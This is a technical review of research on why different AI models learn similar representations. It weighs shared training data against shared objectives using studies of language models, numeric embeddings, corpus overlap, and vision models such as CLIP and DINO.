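The condition $W^{\top}W=I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. An exact solution is $W=UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$.

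The researchers fitted the rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps, which could also stretch or bend the space, came closer to the target vectors on average but found the correct translation only about 81% of the time. Sentence length and a few shared numbers are unlikely to identify one sentence among a thousand, so this result is stronger evidence than the CKA score. Unlike vec2vec, the method needs translated pairs.

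In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) find that, after a similar rotation, the direction from one concept to another is largely the same across released language models. However, those models may well have overlapping training corpora.

### Does the second model use the rotated information?

Matching vectors could still be useless to the model that receives them, so Zhou and colleagues tested this by using activation patching to move facts from one model to another. Suppose the English model processes "The capital of France is", and the German model processes the German equivalent of "The capital of Japan is". The researchers save the English model's vector at the word "France" in each layer and rotate it with the matrix fitted for that layer. They then run the German model and replace its vectors at the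 word for Japan with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer onwards. If the German model can use them, "Paris" should become a more likely answer.

The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs. Across five target languages, the rotated vectors made the English model's answer more likely in 66% to 85% of cases. Using vectors from the same model, which sets a rough upper limit, succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the English ones succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors succeeded less than half the time.

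This is good evidence that the rotation carries usable information, but it is weaker than it sounds. The paper's abstract describes the German model's prediction as flipping to the English model's answer, but the measure counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if "Tokyo" remains the German model's first choice. The researchers also chose, for each language, the starting layer that gave the clearest result. With the starting layer fixed, the rate for German was 80% instead of 85%. For six other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book, the rotation beat random vectors every time, although three of those sets had too few cases for a clear result.

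In terms of the crossed design, these models have different corpora but the same objective. Their representations are far more alike than chance, so models don't need shared documents to form similar ones. But the study never varies the objective, so it can't show that next-token prediction makes them alike. It builds on a 2020 study by Conneau and colleagues, which compared monolingual BERT models trained to fill in missing words. Convergence across languages therefore isn't specific to next-token prediction, though the models in each comparison still shared an objective.

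The corpora also describe the same world. The words for rain and umbrella appear together in both French and English, and Paris is the capital of France in both. Huh and colleagues' proof covers a similar case, in which two learners receive different recordings of the same events. Someone who favours the data explanation could reply that the two corpora contain the same information in different words. A harder test would pair, for example, an English corpus about medicine with a French one about football.

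### How models represent numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a much smaller part of what models learn, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, and change the training data directly. They use a Fourier transform to measure how strongly these vectors repeat at regular intervals. Every system they examined that was trained on natural text showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These systems included recent transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures, and word vectors from the 2010s.

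The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the corpus, without any model. People write round numbers more often than other numbers. This convergence is due to the data, but it is shallow, because anything that picks up on frequency will show the pattern.

A more demanding test is whether a simple linear classifier can read a number's last digit from its vector. Fu and colleagues score this from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 at period 10, which means the classifier named the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. An LSTM, an older type of network, was trained on the same data and scored at chance, although its Fourier peak was higher.

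A small example shows how a strong periodic signal can be useless. Suppose a network represents each number from 0 to 9 by a single value,

$$e(n) = (n \bmod 2) + B\,\lfloor n/2\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. With $B=0.1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so a cut at 0.7 separates them. With $B=10$, the even numbers lie at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the odd ones at 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, so no single cut works. In both cases the odd numbers are higher by exactly 1 on average. The strength of the period-2 signal depends only on that difference, so it is the same in both.

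Sharing a corpus and an objective was therefore not enough to make the networks alike in this respect. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also mattered. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with AdamW, the optimiser used for the LSTM. The LSTM also learned the structure when it had residual connections, which let information bypass a layer.

To find out what in the data produces the structure, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and Muon fixed and damaged the text in different ways:

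| Training text | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most 1 number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, drawn by frequency | Chance |

The Fourier peaks remained after all of these changes. The ability to read off the last digit depended on which words surround a number, which other numbers appear nearby, and how much context the model gets. Swapping the numbers between sequences kept their order but broke their link to the surrounding words, and this reduced the ability more than leaving only one number in each sequence did. This information isn't specific to any document, so two corpora with no text in common could both supply it if both use numbers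 in similar ways.

### The same structure from addition problems

Models can also learn this structure without any natural text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) divides into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 700,789, a model has to produce 245 as the last group, because 456 and 789 make 1,245, and carry 1 to the next group. In general, each group of the answer is

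$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the groups being added and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, a model that solves this has good reason to represent numbers by their remainders. Models trained with either optimiser scored almost perfectly at all three periods.

When every number and sum was below 1,000, each fitted into one token and nothing had to be carried. The models then scored near chance, and what they learned varied with the optimiser and the random seed. The numeral system also mattered, since training on addition in base 15 produced structure at periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

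Web text and addition problems have little in common beyond base-ten notation and a tokeniser, yet training on either produced the same structure. Both training runs used the same kind of loss function, but so did training on shorter sums, which didn't produce the structure. A shared objective seems to produce a shared solution only if the data make that solution useful for reducing the loss, so the objective alone probably doesn't explain the convergence.

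### How separate are the corpora of competing companies?

Commercial models' training data overlaps much more than the Goldfish family's. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) collected what developers had published about their training data. Models in the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi families all drew on Common Crawl, and several also used Wikipedia and collections of books. But the published information mostly ends in 2023. OpenAI, for example, named five sources for GPT-3 but none for GPT-4. The claim that current models share much of their data is therefore a plausible inference from older models.

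Developers can draw on the same crawl but use different pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens. If two developers each picked 6 trillion tokens at random from 100 trillion, only 6% of either corpus would also be in the other. In practice, developers filter for quality instead of picking at random, and similar filters will keep many of the same pages.

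Public collections give some idea of how much separately built corpora overlap. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two teams working independently had kept 9.19 billion tokens of the same Turkish text. In Arabic, the collections C4 and CulturaX shared 9.16 billion tokens, but CulturaX and another web collection shared only 0.41 billion. The percentage shared also depends on which corpus it is measured against. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that CulturaX contains 58% of C4's Tamil text, while C4 contains only 7% of CulturaX's. Similarly, a small company's corpus could lie mostly inside a large company's even if most of the large company's text were not shared.

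It is also unclear how much a given overlap matters. Li and colleagues found that their small networks grew more alike with shared data and with shared tasks. They also calculated how well overlap and similarity predict each other, using the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than data, because they measure how closely similarity tracks overlap, not how much it rises. The figure for tasks also comes from a different set of images and a single architecture.

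### Shared data that leaves no duplicates

Two corpora can have no sentence in common and still teach the same thing. Suppose two developers each collect a million answers from the same teacher model, with randomness in the sampling, so that hardly any answer appears in both sets. The ideal model for either set is one that reproduces the teacher's distribution, as the loss formula shows. Distillation would then pull both models towards the same teacher, but a search for duplicate text would find almost nothing. (Which teacher a developer picks can also affect how varied the student's answers are.)

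Olmo 3's developers name their teacher models, but few others do, so nobody can count how many models share a teacher. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) argue in *Introducing talkie* that all modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through distillation and synthetic data.

Models can also learn from each other by accident, since people post AI-written text online and developers collect it to train the next model. Vu and colleagues analyse this mathematically. In the simplest case, suppose one developer's private data lead to an estimate of 0 for some quantity, and another's lead to 10. Each then trains a new model half on its own data and half on text pooled equally from both old models. The pooled text averages 5, so the new estimates are 2.5 and 7.5. Further rounds change nothing, because the pooled text still averages 5 and each developer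 keeps reusing its own data. The gap between the estimates has halved, although neither developer saw the other's private data.

The researchers also tried this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned each copy on a different set of science or mathematics questions, then retrained all three over 15 rounds. Without pooled text, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's questions, compared with about 2 for the model fine-tuned on them. When half the training data was pooled text, the gap closed. The copies had become more alike in what they could do, though not necessarily in the answers they gave. Starting from the same base model may have made it easier for them to learn from each other.

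In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text that different models had produced without any prompt. Its benchmark scores improved most with its own text, and next most with text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less. Text from a Llama model helped least and often lowered the scores. The study measured performance after light fine-tuning, not similarity between models, so it is only indirect evidence about convergence. But it suggests that AI-written text on the web may affect related models differently from unrelated ones.

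### Models trained on old books and licensed text

The most direct way to test the web's influence is to train a model without it. *Common Corpus* (2025) is a large collection of openly licensed text that contains less than 2% of the pages from the top 1,000 sites in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes another such collection and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it. It compares their benchmark scores with those of models trained on unlicensed text, which measures capability but not how similar the models' answers are.

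Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web text. This is almost exactly the comparison needed to isolate the effect of training data, since everything else was held fixed. However, some later text got through the filters, and talkie has some information about the United Nations.

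The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but Talkie did worse overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues ask how far the web shapes what models are like, but these results again compare only scores, and they don't report how often the two models give the same answer.

Other models trained on old text show that predictions and style do follow the corpus. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability that it and other models assigned to short descriptions of historical events. The models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model's probabilities varied little with the date of the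 event. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 by having it continue passages from the period. It reproduced the period's style much better than a present-day model did, but its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

The difference in style partly disappears once such a model becomes a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides as examples instead of modern chat transcripts, then applied preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common in popular web articles. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models imitate writing from earlier periods, includes talkie and concludes that no model fully escapes "a shared LLM style".

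The judge may have passed on modern habits. Talkie's post-training also included some modern text, since its final stage used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Alternatively, any model trained to predict text may write in a recognisable way, whatever its corpus. TypewriterLM could help decide between these explanations, because Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it only on answers built from the words of historical passages, plus a short list of function words. If its answers also show the shared style, modern answers in post-training can't be the whole explanation.

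## In vision models, which matters more, the images or the objective?

Nearly all language models start from the same pretraining objective, so comparing them shows little about the effect of changing it. But researchers have built good image models with three kinds of objective, and in some experiments they used the same photographs for each.

Changing a vision model's objective often means adding or removing data as well. A classifier learns to predict the category that people assigned to a photograph, usually from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Self-supervised models need no labels. SimCLR alters each photograph in two ways and learns to give both versions similar representations, while a masked autoencoder (MAE) fills in hidden parts of an image. Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN learn which caption belongs to which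 picture. Labels and captions add facts that the pixels don't contain, so these three kinds of model receive different information even when they train on the same photographs.

### Do differently trained models fail on different images?

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, ran an early and broad test with 82 models. Their reference model was ResNet-50, a standard classifier that gets 76.5% of ImageNet's test images right. They paired it with other models and measured the share of images that exactly one of the two classified correctly, which they call error inconsistency. Two very accurate models have few errors to differ on, so the main comparisons include only models with 74% to 78% accuracy.

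Inconsistency was lowest when only the random seed changed. On average, it was higher when models had different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), followed by different architectures, then different objectives, and was highest with different datasets. Combining models that disagreed more also gave better results. ResNet-50 combined with ALIGN, which is 75.5% accurate on its own, reached 83.4%, while two ResNet-50s with different seeds reached 77.3%.

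The last column gives these figures as error correlations, which partly adjust for accuracy. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and error inconsistency $d$, both are wrong on a share $(e_1+e_2-d)/2$ of the images. Each correlation comes from putting this share into Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors and solving for the correlation.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main change | Accuracy | Error inconsistency | Error correlation |
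|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 0.085 | 0.76 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 0.128 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Architecture | 74.6% | 0.147 | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 (a transformer) | Data and architecture | 77.9% | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| ALIGN | Data and objective | 75.5% | 0.230 | 0.37 |
| BiT | Data | 65.6% | 0.274 | 0.35 |

Even ALIGN's errors are far from independent of ResNet-50's. Independent errors would give an inconsistency of about 0.36 at these accuracies.

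The evidence for ranking datasets above objectives is thin. Only two models in the accuracy band count as changing the objective alone. One, a small transformer trained by distillation, also has a different architecture from ResNet-50. The other, SimCLR, finished its training on ImageNet labels, which was ResNet-50's task, so the comparison may understate how much a different objective matters. The most divergent models, ALIGN and CLIP, changed both the objective and the data, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge. ViT-S/16 kept the classification objective but was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and it disagreed with ResNet-50 about as much as SimCLR did.

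BiT, in the last row, falls outside the accuracy band but is more informative about the effect of data. It is a classifier trained on JFT, a separate and much larger collection of labelled photographs, so it has the same kind of objective as ResNet-50 but different images and categories. Its errors correlate with ResNet-50's about as weakly as ALIGN's do, so new data can apparently produce this much divergence without a new kind of objective. Some of the divergence may be an artefact, though, because the researchers had to map BiT's categories onto ImageNet's, and a poor mapping adds errors that ResNet-50 doesn't make.

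Training on ImageNet labels seems to remove part of the difference. A version of BiT fine-tuned on them had an error correlation of 0.52 with ResNet-50, instead of 0.35. For ALIGN, adding a classifier fitted to the same labels raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.48. Both models also became much more accurate, which may explain some of the increase, but the correlation rose for both the classifier (BiT) and the image-text model (ALIGN).

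The kinds of images that models fail on also suggest that the data matters more. CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on images of human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on images of nature. A model with a different architecture showed no such pattern. CLIP and SimCLR differed in the same way as CLIP and ResNet-50, even though CLIP and SimCLR both learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. The researchers suspect that CLIP's web data is largely responsible.

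### Are the same models alike on every set of images?

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, emphasize the objective instead. They compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of test images, including everyday objects, flowers, satellite pictures and medical scans. For each test set, they calculated the CKA similarity of all 2,016 pairs of models. They then correlated the similarities from one test set with those from another. A high correlation means that the pairs most alike on one set are also the most alike on the other.

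This measures how consistent the similarities are, not how high they are. Suppose three pairs of models have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on flowers, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on medical scans. The correlation is 1, although every pair is much less alike on the scans. Suppose instead that the similarities are 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on flowers, and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 on scans. The correlation is −1, although every pair is very similar on both sets.

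Across all pairs of test sets, the correlation averaged 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text models and classifiers. Architecture made little difference, and model size made some. Image-text models had the most similar representations of any group, but their similarities were less consistent than those of self-supervised models. So the title's claim that the objective "drives" consistency doesn't mean that a shared objective has the largest effect on similarity itself. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers and image-text models learn particular categories, which are less useful for images outside those categories.

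Their sample can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, as they admit. None of the 14 image-text models learned from ImageNet, and no other model learned from the largest web collections. All nine models trained on the larger version of ImageNet were classifiers. Comparing the 37 models trained on standard ImageNet is fairer, because 16 are self-supervised and 21 are classifiers, but it doesn't test the effect of an image-text objective. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) has the same problem, and calls its results on training method "not definitive" because method and dataset size are strongly correlated.

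As a check, Ciernik and colleagues chose six reference models, two for each kind of objective, with matched architectures and sizes. Self-supervised models were still more consistent. Architecture and size are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the reference models' training data also differed.

They also varied the images while holding the objective fixed. They compared versions of four convolutional networks, an older type of image model, trained to classify objects in ImageNet with versions trained to classify scenes in the Places365 collection. Similarities among the scene models were more consistent than those among the ImageNet models. So the data can affect consistency too, at least when one collection covers a narrower subject. However, each group had only four models, so each correlation within a group is based on just six pairs.

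Whether better models converge also depends on the test images. On sets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, but on ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models had quite different ones. ImageNet's photographs are more varied, so there may be several ways to classify them correctly, for example by using an object's background as well as its shape.

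### Does CLIP's robustness come from its images?

The evidence that data matters is clearer in studies of robustness, which measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar kinds of images. A typical ImageNet classifier loses about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test, while CLIP loses only about 6. CLIP was trained on different images, with captions and a different objective, so any of these could explain its advantage.

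Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. Because more accurate models usually also do better on unfamiliar images, they measured effective robustness,

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{2}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{1}(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar images, and $\beta$ predicts the second from the first for ordinary ImageNet models. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet get 63% on the new test, a model that falls from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

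To change the objective but not the images, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models to classify these photographs and another to match them with their text, as CLIP does. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on most of the unfamiliar test sets. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the text-processing part of OpenAI's model raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

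The second experiment used about 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC, a more varied collection. A CLIP model trained on them reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the unfamiliar sets. For comparison, the researchers combined SimCLR training on the images alone with a short classification stage, taking labels from captions that contained a category's name. This model reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with effective robustness close to CLIP's. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than those trained on ImageNet. Several other self-supervised methods gave little or no extra robustness when applied to ImageNet.

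Together, these experiments come close to a crossed design. Models trained on ImageNet photographs did not gain much robustness from either matching captions or learning from images alone, while both CLIP and the nearly text-free alternative were robust when trained on YFCC photographs. Robustness varied with the images, and there is no obvious sign that this effect depends on the objective.

There are two reasons not to take this as a general answer. First, many of these models were weak. Trained on the recaptioned photographs, for example, the caption-matching model got 31.5% of ImageNet right and the classifier 48.7%. A follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget (2023)*, also notes the low accuracies and describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Second, robustness is scored for each model separately, so equal scores don't show that training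 on the same images made the models alike. Two models that each recognise 60 of 100 sketches may recognise the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common.

### Similar brain scores, different representations

Neuroscientists compare vision models by how well the models' activations predict brain activity. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) did this for 224 models, changing one property at a time where they could. Architecture and objective made little difference when other factors stayed the same. The training images, or "visual diet", had the largest and most consistent effect.

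This result favours data, but only for how well models predict brain activity. Many models predicted it about equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues conclude that the usual methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. These methods fit a new set of weights that turns a model's activations into predictions, so two models can score the same if both contain the relevant information, even if they arrange it differently.

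Training on a larger image collection doesn't necessarily make a network better at predicting the activity of neurons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compares networks of two architectures trained on four collections. Those trained on ImageNet predicted neural activity better than those trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. But the collections are annotated differently, so the training task probably differed too.

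### The same photographs under two objectives

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study that used stronger models. It trained CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method, on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. A simple classifier fitted to each model's representations did almost equally well on ImageNet, with 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

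On finer distinctions, the two models differed greatly:

| Test | Released CLIP | Released DINO | CLIP, same images | DINO, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 80.8% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 74.9% | 71.0% | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 89.7% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |

When CLIP and DINO were trained on the same images, CLIP's lead on ImageNet disappeared, which suggests that the lead came from the data. Its lead of about 20 points on identifying car models didn't shrink. Captions can name the exact model of a car, and DINO trains without captions, so this difference probably depends on the information in the text as much as on how the loss uses it. Liu and colleagues also trained CLIP with a different formula for matching images with captions. When they connected the new model to a language model, average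 accuracy on questions about images changed only from 41.4% to 40.8%.

The researchers then looked for image pairs that one model represented as very similar and the other didn't. CLIP grouped images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, while DINO grouped images with similar colours and styles. So two models can learn from the same photographs, reach the same accuracy and still differ in which images they treat as similar. Because the researchers chose pairs on which the models disagreed, these examples illustrate how the models differ but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

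Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on 2 billion web images, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. DINOv2 again received only the images. They connected each vision model to the same language model and tested how well the combined system answered questions about pictures. CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, but DINOv2 kept improving and had a higher average score from 5 billion onwards.

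The result weakens the case that CLIP's abilities require captions. CLIP was still better at reading text and charts, while DINOv2 was better at questions that depend on visual detail. The gap in reading largely closed after the biggest DINOv2 model had processed 8 billion images. An MAE trained on the same images was better at reading than DINOv2 but worse at other tasks, so the choice of self-supervised objective also affects what a model does well. These scores don't measure whether the two methods' representations became more alike as their abilities did.

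Fan and colleagues also trained DINOv2 on different images with the same objective. They kept either the half of the collection that contained some text or the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. All models had 2 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion examples, counting repeats, so each image appeared more often in the smaller selections (about 77 times for the charts and documents).

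| Objective | Images | Text and charts | Visual detail | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 36.1 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | All | 26.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2 | Those with some text | 33.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| DINOv2 | Charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

For text and charts, replacing DINOv2 with CLIP adds 9.3 points. Keeping DINOv2 but limiting its training images to charts and documents adds 13.6 points, while limiting them to images with some text adds only 6.4. Whether the data or the objective appears to matter more therefore depends on how extreme a change of data the researchers choose. These results also can't show how much more one matters than the other, because there is no common unit for the distance between two datasets and the distance between two objectives.

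One of their comparisons does measure similarity between models. They used the method of Huh and colleagues to compare DINOv2 models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia. A version trained on the 2 billion web images was more similar to the language models than the original DINOv2, which learned from 142 million selected images. Similarity rose further when the largest version saw 8 billion examples instead of 2 billion. So changing the data can bring a vision model closer to a language model even when the vision model's objective stays the same. The cause could be that the images are more varied or, as in the earlier comparisons of images and text, that their subjects overlap more with those of web text.

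### A 2026 comparison of 162 models

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of the features that vision models share. The researchers gave 162 models 22,248 photographs of objects and broke down each model's pattern of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions, such as one on which animals score highly or one for a certain colour. To measure a dimension's universality, they matched dimensions one-to-one between models, as closely as possible, and averaged the strength of that dimension's matches. The scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than random and 1 means perfect agreement.

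The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The most universal dimensions mainly separated kinds of object, whereas the least universal ones varied more among photographs of the same kind. People who labelled a sample of the dimensions could find no clear meaning in 78% of the low-universality ones, compared with 4% of the high-universality ones. Models thus agree most on broad kinds of object, as Koepke and colleagues found for image and text models.

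Mahner and colleagues then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one factor. Their clearest result about the objective comes from 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task. Networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that learned tasks such as removing noise. The type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation in universality. But all 25 networks scored low on universality compared with the full set of models, which the researchers attribute to the networks' narrow training.

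Nine models trained on YFCC photographs with SimCLR, CLIP or a combination of both did not differ significantly by objective. The objective may still matter, because its estimated effect was large (38% of the variation) and nine models are too few to measure it reliably.

Seven CLIP models shared an architecture and objective but were trained on different image collections. Universality varied less among them than in random groups of seven models. But the collections all consist of captioned web images, and several draw on Common Crawl. Models trained on standard ImageNet didn't differ significantly from those trained on its larger version. Both comparisons involve related collections, so they can't show what a very different set of images would do.

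The researchers conclude that no single factor explains universality, which is a fair summary of their comparisons. But universality, like robustness, is a score for one model, so two models can have the same universality without having a dimension in common. For example, model A might share its animal and food dimensions with most other models, while model B shares its tool and vehicle dimensions with just as many. The comparisons also change one factor at a time, so they can't detect an interaction between objective and images.

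### What the comparisons can and can't rank

Which matters more depends on the outcome. In the experiments that come closest to varying the images and the objective independently, the images have the larger effect on robustness. When the images are fixed, the objective still changes which pictures a model treats as similar and which fine distinctions it can make. BiT suggests that new data can produce large differences in errors between models without a new kind of objective. However, no experiment here measures error correlation across all four combinations of two image collections and two objectives.

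Such an experiment looks feasible. Liu and colleagues trained their models on four processors in three days, so adding a second collection of 10 million images and several seeds would take far less computing than the same design for large language models. The table shows how far existing comparisons are from this experiment. Only those that score pairs of models measure directly whether two models are alike.

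| Comparison | Varied | Held fixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, SimCLR and ResNet-50 | Objective in the first stage | Images, approximate accuracy | Error inconsistency, per pair |
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, ALIGN and ResNet-50 | Images and objective | Approximate accuracy | Error inconsistency, per pair |
| Ciernik and colleagues, all 64 models | Objective, images, architecture and size, with overlaps | Test images and similarity measure | Consistency of similarity, for groups of pairs |
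| Ciernik and colleagues, objects and scenes | Images and labels | Kind of objective, architectures | Consistency of similarity, for groups of pairs |
| Fang and colleagues, recaptioned ImageNet | Objective and annotation | Images | Effective robustness, per model |
| Fang and colleagues, YFCC and ImageNet | Images | Similar objectives | Effective robustness, per model |
| Conwell and colleagues | Architecture, objective or images | Other factors, where possible | Brain prediction, per model |
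| Liu and colleagues | Objective, with or without captions | Images, architecture, length of training | Accuracy, per model; selected disagreements, per pair |
| Fan and colleagues, CLIP and DINOv2 | Objective, with or without captions | Images, model size | Answers to questions about images, per model |
| Fan and colleagues, filtered images | Images | Objective, model size, examples seen | Answers to questions about images, per model |
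| Mahner and colleagues, 25 tasks | Objective | Images, architecture | Universality, per model |
| Mahner and colleagues, seven CLIP models | Images and captions | Objective, architecture | Universality, per model |

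## Does the sameness of chatbots begin in pretraining or in post-training?

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and researchers can compare its answers before and after each one. If answers become alike at one stage, the data and objective used in that stage are the likely causes.

Most of these comparisons measure within-model repetition, while Patel's puzzle about competing companies concerns between-model similarity.

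### How similar are answers after each stage?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness begins in pretraining. They studied two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, a series that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. After each post-training stage, they collected 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The table shows the average embedding similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

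| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on preferences or rewards. The requests that drew the most uniform answers also stayed largely the same from one stage to the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

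Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, but they look larger when measured as distances between answers. In the 8B Tülu model, the average distance fell by about a third during DPO, from 0.294 after SFT to 0.198. It fell about as much in the 70B Tülu model, and by 13% to 15% in the Olmo models.

The table leaves out base models, which need different prompts because they continue a text instead of answering a request. It therefore can't show whether SFT made the answers similar or the models already tended towards similar answers before it.

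### Can fine-tuning teach a model a new favourite?

To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of prompts with good answers, and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the model later favoured for those topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each topic.

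The model had a clear favourite metaphor for four of the five topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. The model had learned only the format from the fine-tuning data, so the favourites presumably came from pretraining.

Next, they added one example for each test topic and trained the model again. If the example used the image that was already most popular, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. If it used the sixth most popular image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. Food images, as in "Time is a sandwich", didn't take hold at all, and the model still described time as a river in 48% of its answers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite image but can't introduce one.

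That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a food image for time did take hold after five to seven repetitions of the example. There may be no sharp line between amplifying an existing image and introducing a new one. Suppose each copy of an example multiplies an image's odds by five (an invented figure). One copy raises an image that starts at 40% of answers to 77%, and one that starts at 1% to 5%. An image that starts at 1 in 100,000 stays very rare after one copy, but reaches 3% after five, 14% after six and 44% after seven. Real training is messier, but an image can stay rare after one example and become common after seven without any special barrier to new ideas.

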